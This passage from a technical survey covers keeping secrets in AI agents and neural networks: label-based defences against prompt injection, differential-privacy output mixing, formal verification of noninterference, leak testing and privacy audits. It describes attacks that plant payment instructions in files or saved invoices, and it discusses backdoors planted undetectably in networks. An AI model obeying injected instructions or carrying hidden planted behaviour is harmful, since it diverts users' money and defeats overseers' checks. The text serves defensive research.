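These figures come from 16 tasks, each tried three times, so the margins of error are wide (about 19 points for Randori's 75% and 27 for CaMeL's 38%). Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded. Both were the same attack on the same task, which told the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it. The attacker had replaced the file.

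The labels are only partly responsible for this. About two-thirds of the attacks needed a tool that the agent's program would never call for the task, so they would normally have failed even without labels. The attacks described in the paper try to divert payments, so the results are better evidence about trust than about secrecy.

### Agents that remember

An agent that keeps information between requests can save an attacker's data during one request and act on it in a later one. In Girrens and Wang's example, a user asks an agent on Monday to save the details of an invoice, which contains an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it.

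In SPA, a model writes a complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The system checks the labels along every branch of the plan and rejects it if any step breaks a rule. It saves results with their labels. On later days, the planner receives only a description of each result, such as "invoice details", not its contents. When a plan retrieves the invoice, the original label comes back with it, so the payment tool can still reject the account number.

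Because the check happens before the program runs, a rejection depends on the labels, not the secret values. But SPA saves results only when a request finishes successfully. If a secret value caused Monday's run to fail, Tuesday's planner could learn this from the missing description.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on 97 AgentDojo tasks and on a version that splits each task into several requests. Turning on the label checks reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29% on the original version and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the split one. Attacks succeeded in at most 0.4% of runs even without the checks, because the planner never reads the attacker's text. The tests therefore give much clearer evidence that the checks reduce task completion than that they improve security. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their attacks were a weak test of instructions that stay inactive until a later request.

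### Limiting the secret's influence on each word

A designer can limit how much a secret affects each token instead of blocking it completely, much as differential privacy limits the effect of a training record. One way is to run the model twice, once with the full context and once with the secret masked, and mix the two sets of probabilities. The mix gives the full run as much weight as possible while keeping every token's probability within a fixed factor of its probability in the masked run.

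Suppose the masked run gives each digit a probability of 0.1, while the full run gives the 4 a probability of 1. If the permitted factor is e^0.1, or about 1.105, the 4 can have a probability of at most about 0.11 in the mixture, so the full run supplies only 1.2% of it.

The factors for each token multiply over a reply, so for a 200-token reply to satisfy differential privacy with an epsilon of 8 between any two PINs, each factor can be at most e^0.02. The full run then supplies about 0.2% of the mixture at the digit. More careful accounting can relax this limit somewhat in exchange for a small delta.

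The loss of quality depends on how much the output relies on the secret. When the secret makes no difference to the next word, the two runs give the same prediction, so mixing them does not reduce quality. A summary of Anna's medical notes with only her name masked might read almost normally. But if a question can be answered only from the masked text, the reply will contain almost none of the answer.

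Segal and colleagues tested SUBMIX, a related method that protects training data by mixing the outputs of several models. They adjusted it to predict film reviews about as well as DOMBA. The attack that scored 0.62 against DOMBA then scored 0.80 against SUBMIX, close to the 0.83 it scored against an unprotected model. SUBMIX needs many models to give a meaningful guarantee, and this test used three.

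### Tracking information inside the model

The proofs about modules, retrieval and labels assume that the language model may copy anything from its input to its output. They therefore hold for any model, but they can't show that a model has read a secret and left it out of its answer. If Anna's assistant reads her calendar and then writes a soup recipe for a colleague, the recipe gets a private label even if it has nothing to do with the calendar. This caution is reasonable because Fairoze and colleagues could sometimes recover secret digits from unrelated text.

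Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, call it an open challenge to calculate how labels should pass through a language model. For now, they write, one can only assume that the output carries every label on the input. As an agent works, more and more of its data then carries every label, and the labels no longer distinguish one piece of data from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) still describes the problem as open, and adds that nobody knows what unit of text a label should apply to, since a model reads its context as one stream of tokens. A designer could label each message, or each website that the text came from.

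*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests three ways forward. A label could record how much information an output carries about each input, as in quantitative information flow. A program could remove or alter inputs and measure how the distribution of the agent's actions changes. These tests would have to cover every value the secret might have, or the labels could leak the secret, as they did with Anna's calendar. Or researchers could work out what the network calculates internally and attach labels to those steps. All three require studying the particular network, which proofs based on a system's structure were meant to avoid.

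## Checking whether a finished network meets the definition

A researcher can try to prove that a network meets a definition of secrecy, or test it for violations. A proof covers every possible input, including prompts no tester would think of, but current tools can produce one only for small networks. Testing works on networks of any size, but it can't show that a network has no leaks.

### Two copies of one network

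Most verification tools for neural networks check properties of single runs, such as whether any input in a given range pushes the output above some limit. Noninterference concerns pairs of runs, so these tools can't check it directly.

A construction called self-composition gets around this. Suppose a network N takes a secret s and a public input q. One builds a larger network that contains two copies of N, gives both copies the same q, and gives them separate secrets s and s′. A final step subtracts one output from the other:

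D(q, s, s′) = N(s, q) − N(s′, q)

N satisfies noninterference exactly when D is 0 for every q, s and s′. This condition concerns single runs of the larger network, so an ordinary verification tool can try to check it.

*Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) extends this to other two-run conditions by attaching two small helper networks. One generates the pairs of inputs to compare. The other takes both outputs and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the outputs are acceptable. If the outputs y and y′ may differ by up to δ, that number is δ minus the largest difference between them. A programmer builds the helpers by hand, without training, from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0.

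The method also works for a model that samples its tokens at random, because the network computes the token scores without any random choices. If the scores are the same for both secrets, so are the probabilities. The public input must include both the prompt and the reply so far.

Self-composition does not work for generalised noninterference, which requires that for any two runs a suitable third run exists. Beutner and Finkbeiner treat this condition as a game in which an opponent builds the first two runs step by step and the verifier responds by building the third. The verifier may lose even when a suitable third run exists, because choosing it can require knowing the opponent's later moves.

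### How hard is the question?

Wurm (2026) proves in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* that deciding whether a ReLU network satisfies noninterference is co-NP-complete. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. A co-NP problem is complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every other problem in co-NP.

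Noninterference is in co-NP because every violation has a short proof that can be checked quickly. If a network violates noninterference, some q, s and s′ make two copies of it, one given q and s and the other q and s′, produce different outputs. The proof is a list of which ReLUs receive a positive number in each copy. Once that list is fixed, every ReLU either passes its input on or outputs 0, so both copies become linear functions. Linear programming can then quickly find inputs that match the list and give different outputs. Finding the right list in the first place may take very long, because with k ReLUs there are 2ᵏ possible lists.

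The other half of the proof starts from 3-SAT, a well-known hard problem. A 3-SAT formula has n true-or-false variables and m clauses, each made up of three alternatives, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The problem is to decide whether some choice of values satisfies every clause. Wurm turns the formula into a network that counts the satisfied clauses when its inputs are 0s and 1s. Fractional inputs never give a higher count than the 0s and 1s they round to. A final ReLU subtracts m − 1 from the count, so the output is above 0 only if the inputs round to values that satisfy all m clauses.

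Suppose all the inputs are secret. If no choice of values satisfies the formula, the output is always 0 and the network satisfies noninterference. If some choice satisfies it, the output is 1 for that choice but 0 when every input is one half, so the network violates noninterference. The network needs only about 4n + 2m nodes, so anyone who could quickly decide noninterference could also quickly solve 3-SAT.

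### Allowing a tolerance

Wurm considers exact noninterference the wrong specification for a trained network, which will usually fail it by a tiny margin. Practitioners want a version with a tolerance, and Wurm writes that this version "sits a level higher".

That remark is about a condition Wurm calls output indistinguishability, which compares two sets of inputs, such as patients with and without a diagnosis. For every input in one set, some input in the other must give an output within δ of the first input's output. A condition of the form "for every x there is some x′" belongs to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes with NP and co-NP on its first level. Wurm proves that output indistinguishability is no higher than the second level, and conjectures that it is among the hardest problems there.

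A more direct way to add a tolerance is to require

|N(s, q) − N(s′, q)| ≤ δ for every q, s and s′

This condition contains only "for every" quantifiers, so Wurm's general argument for first-level problems places it in co-NP, along with exact noninterference. The hardness proof also carries over for any δ below 1, because the 3-SAT network's output can change from 0 to 1. Wurm lists as an open problem whether a condition between the two can be both meaningful for trained models and decidable at the first level, and the direct version appears to be such a condition.

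The direct version also gives better protection than output indistinguishability. Suppose the secret s is 0 or 1, the query q is any number from 0 to 1, and the network outputs |s − q|. For either secret, the output can be any number from 0 to 1, so output indistinguishability holds even with δ = 0. But an observer who sends q = 0.2 gets 0.2 if the secret is 0 and 0.8 if it is 1. The network fails the direct version for every δ below 1. Output indistinguishability has the same weakness as Sutherland's nondeducibility, since it depends only on which outputs are possible.

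The protection a given δ provides depends on what the observer sees. The secret is better protected when the observer sees only sampled text than when they see the scores to many decimal places, which can reveal differences far smaller than δ. If changing the secret moves each token's score by at most δ, the softmax function changes each token's probability by a factor of at most e^(2δ), with one factor of e^δ from the token's own score and one from the total over all tokens. This is differential privacy with an epsilon of 2δ per token. A proof that no score ever moves by more than 0.02 would therefore guarantee an epsilon of at most 8 for a 200-token reply.

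### What the hardness result implies now

Until October 2026, many researchers would have drawn a stronger conclusion from Wurm's proof, that the time to decide noninterference can grow exponentially with the size of the network. They would have relied on the compactness of Wurm's translation and on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which stated that, for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

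OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis that month. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the exponent in the new running time as roughly n log log n / √(log n), which grows slightly more slowly than n. An exponential lower bound for verification now needs a different justification.

The refutation doesn't make verification faster, though. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm is just an exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a formula with that many. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT solvers already use.

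Fortnow also notes that whether P equals NP is still an open question. If they differ, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can decide noninterference for every ReLU network in polynomial time. Many individual networks could still be easy to check. For example, if a network multiplies its secret inputs by zero in the first layer, anyone can confirm noninterference by reading those weights.

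### What verifiers have handled

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, used two copies of the network to check fairness, which requires that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as gender, does not change the network's decision. This condition is close to noninterference. They ignored pairs of inputs for which the first decision had low confidence, because any useful classifier has borderline cases where a small change in the input changes the decision.

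The tested networks had at most 50 neurons. The tool took about 10 seconds to prove that a credit-scoring network met the condition for gender whenever its confidence exceeded 50%. For a network that predicted whether defendants would reoffend, the tool found violations involving ethnicity at a threshold of 99% confidence. It proved the condition only at a threshold of 99.9%. That proof took nearly three hours and doesn't cover most of the network's decisions.

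*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) handles larger networks with a tool called SABRE. For each neuron, SABRE tracks the range of possible differences between the two runs. This is often much more precise than tracking each run separately, because constants added in both runs cancel out and a ReLU cannot enlarge a difference. If the range at the output stays within the tolerance, the proof is complete. Otherwise, SABRE picks a neuron, splits the problem into positive and negative differences there, and tries again.

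| Task | Neurons | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft control | 305 | 230 | 109 |
| Handwritten digits, simpler network | 1,034 | 156 | 85 |
| Handwritten digits, larger network | 9,518 | 156 | 50 |
| Photographs of objects | 4,862 | 158 | 33 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 42 |

The tool solved 319 of the 817 problems (39%), with time limits of seven minutes to two hours per problem. The image problems covered only images in which no pixel differed from a chosen picture by more than 12/256 of the brightness range, whereas noninterference has to hold for every public input.

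These problems let every input change slightly between the two runs, while a secrecy problem would hold the public inputs fixed and let the secret take any value. A separate test suggests that problems are easier to solve when fewer inputs can change. SABRE solved 41 of 45 problems when an eighth of the inputs could change, and 24 of 45 when all of them could.

Language models are far larger than SABRE's largest network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes networks with more than a few million neurons as a challenge even for ordinary properties of a single run. Llama 3 8B, a small language model, has about 459,000 neurons in its feed-forward layers alone and computes them again for every token. A context of 1,000 tokens therefore involves about 459 million neuron values, about 48,000 times as many as in SABRE's largest network.

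Language models also use operations that Wurm's proof of co-NP membership doesn't cover. Their attention layers multiply computed values together, so fixing which neurons are active no longer makes the network linear. For the usual sigmoid functions, which are smooth curves instead of ReLU's two straight pieces, Wurm shows that deciding noninterference is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution. That may be harder than any problem in co-NP. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic also may not hold on a real computer, which rounds numbers.

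### Checking one request, one output or one person's record

If the secret is a four-digit PIN, a developer can check a single prompt without a verifier by running the model with all 10,000 PINs and comparing the probabilities it gives for the next token. This shows, up to rounding, whether noninterference holds for the first token after that prompt. But a complete proof has to cover every prompt and every partial reply, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens.

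Trying every value is also infeasible for longer secrets, such as a 128-bit key. Fixing the prompt does not make the general problem easy, because the networks in Wurm's hardness proof have no public input.

Wurm also considers what a single published output reveals about the input behind it. Suppose a hospital publishes a list of numbers that a network computed from a patient's record. If all the records that could have produced those numbers are nearly identical, the list reveals the patient's record. Deciding whether the possible records are this similar is also co-NP-complete, and a tool can check it with two copies of the network whose outputs must fall in the same small region. But a wide range of possible records doesn't guarantee secrecy, because one of them may be far more likely than the rest.

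Checking whether a network keeps a training record secret means comparing networks trained with and without that record. In 2023, Reshef and colleagues proposed a condition called local differential classification privacy, which requires a classifier to give the same answer for every input in a small neighbourhood, whether it was trained on the whole dataset or with any one record left out. Checking this directly would mean training a separate network for each record. Reshef and colleagues instead train a small sample of these networks and use it to predict a range for each weight that very probably covers that weight's value in the others. They then verify all the networks within those ranges at once. The condition protects only the classifier's final answer, and only for inputs in the chosen neighbourhood.

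### Counting outputs

A verifier that finds a violation doesn't show how large the leak is, but for some networks we can measure it by counting the possible outputs. If a network makes no random choices and every secret is equally likely, the min-entropy leakage for a given public input is log₂ of the number of different outputs it can produce. Listing every output may be impossible, but a computer can estimate how many there are.

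The usual way to estimate the number of possible outputs is to add random yes-or-no conditions that each rule out about half of them. If a solver finds that nine outputs satisfy seven such conditions at once, there are about 9 × 2⁷ = 1,152 possible outputs, and the leakage is about 10.2 bits. If the count is wrong by a factor of two, the leakage is off by only one bit.

Wurm cites 2019 work by Baluta and colleagues, who applied approximate counting to neural networks. Finding the exact count is at least as hard as deciding whether a network satisfies noninterference for a given public input, because the network satisfies it exactly when the count is one.

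### How many prompts a test needs

For language models, the practical option is testing. Suppose a model prints its secret in response to one prompt in a million. The probability that N random prompts all miss the leak is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)ᴺ

If a network leaks on one prompt in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once. In general, a leak with probability p per prompt takes about 3/p prompts to detect with that probability. A service that answers a billion prompts a day would leak about 1,000 times a day at the same rate.

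If an evaluator tries 3 million randomly drawn prompts and none reveals the secret, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about one in a million, but only for prompts drawn in the same way. The bound doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses prompts deliberately. If a model reveals its secret only after a particular sequence of six tokens, a random six-token sequence from a vocabulary of 100,000 has one chance in 10³⁰ of matching it, while an attacker who has learned the sequence needs only one prompt.

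The calculation also assumes that the evaluator can recognise the leak from a single reply. Anna's assistant said "I'm sorry" in 10% of its replies when she had a dentist's appointment and in 40% when she had chemotherapy. An evaluator can detect this leak only by comparing frequencies across many replies. With about 40 replies for each calendar, a test can detect the difference 95% of the time, with a 5% false alarm rate. If the frequencies were 10% and 11%, the test would need about 20,000 replies for each. The evaluator must also choose which secrets to compare, and four-digit PINs alone form nearly 50 million pairs.

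### Why measured leakage is a lower bound

Researchers such as Fairoze and colleagues train a decoder to guess the secret instead of comparing every pair. The decoder's success rate gives only a lower bound on the leakage. If the decoder fails, the information may still be there in a form that it can't decode, or the leak may appear only under other prompts.

Some estimates can also overstate leakage. Suppose an evaluator collects one long reply for each of 10,000 PINs and calculates the mutual information directly from the observed frequencies. The replies will probably all differ, so each one corresponds to exactly one PIN in the sample. The calculation then gives the full 13.3 bits of leakage, even for a model that never had access to the PIN. Evaluators avoid this error by testing a decoder on secrets not used to train it and by allowing for chance in the results.

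### What access to the weights adds

An evaluator who has the weights can compute probabilities directly instead of estimating them from samples. In the water example, one word's probability changed from 0.310000 to 0.310001. Detecting that change from sampled text as reliably as in the test of Anna's assistant would take about 4.6 trillion replies from each network, but an evaluator with both sets of weights could detect it by running each network once.

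Whole replies are harder, because there are too many possible ones to list. But an evaluator can compute the probability of any *given* reply under two different secrets by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Let P and Q be the distributions of replies under the two secrets. The total variation distance between them is the average, over replies x drawn from P, of

max(0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x))

Each term is between 0 and 1, so the average over 10,000 replies has a standard error of at most 0.005. Unlike a decoder's success rate, this estimate can also put an upper limit on the distance. If the estimate is 0.02, the true distance is almost certainly below 0.04, and no observer who sees one reply to that prompt can tell the two secrets apart much better than chance. An interface that reports the probability of any text under any secret would be enough for this calculation.

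The estimate applies only to the prompt and pair of secrets that the evaluator tried. An evaluator who has the weights can search for worse cases by calculating which changes to a prompt would make the outputs for two secrets differ more. But the search can stop at a prompt that is worse than similar prompts and not the worst overall, so failing to find a worse case does not prove that none exists.

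### Auditing differential privacy

A differential privacy audit tests a developer's claim about epsilon. The auditor trains many models, some with a particular record and some without it, and uses an attack to guess which models had the record. If the claim is true, any attack must satisfy

P(attack says "present" | present) ≤ e^ε × P(attack says "present" | absent) + δ

Suppose the attack outputs "present" for 50% of the models trained with the record and 5% of the others. If δ is 0, e^ε must be at least 10, so ε is at least 2.3. If the developer claimed an ε of 1 and the auditor trained enough models to rule out chance, the claim is false. Either the proof is wrong or the software doesn't meet the proof's assumptions.

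An audit can't confirm a claim, since a better attack might have succeeded. The number of models also limits how large an epsilon an audit can detect. Suppose the attack makes no mistakes on 1,000 models with the record and 1,000 without. Its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, by the same calculation as for rare leaks. The auditor can therefore conclude only that epsilon is at least about ln(1,000/3), or 5.8. Showing that epsilon is at least 8 would take roughly 9,000 models without the record.

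Training thousands of large language models is impractical, but Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski showed in 2023 that one training run can be enough. The auditor prepares many test records, tosses a coin for each to decide whether to include it in the training data, and then uses the trained model to guess which records were included. Under pure differential privacy, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If the auditor guesses 900 out of 1,000 correctly, ε is at least about 2.0 with 95% confidence.

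The auditor has to add the records before training, so this audit doesn't work on a finished network. Inspecting the weights can't confirm an epsilon either, because differential privacy is a property of the training procedure, and a non-private procedure could by chance produce the same network as a private one.

### Deliberately hidden behaviour

All these tests are less reliable if whoever trained the network wanted to hide something. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a network can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test can detect.

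Their cryptographic theorem concerns particular constructions, so it doesn't imply that ordinary networks contain such behaviour, or that evaluators can't find accidental leaks. Fairoze and colleagues found many such leaks. The theorem and Wurm's complexity results don't imply each other. Wurm explains that the theorem is about networks that somebody built deliberately, while the complexity results are about the hardest networks that could exist.

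A valid proof of noninterference would still rule out a planted leak, since it covers every input, including a secret trigger. But suppose no efficient test could distinguish networks with a planted leak from honestly trained ones. Then no efficient tool could prove noninterference for the honestly trained networks, because it would always fail on the ones with the leak and so would distinguish the two. A developer who controls the training can check the code and data instead of the finished weights, or build the surrounding system so that the network never receives the secret.
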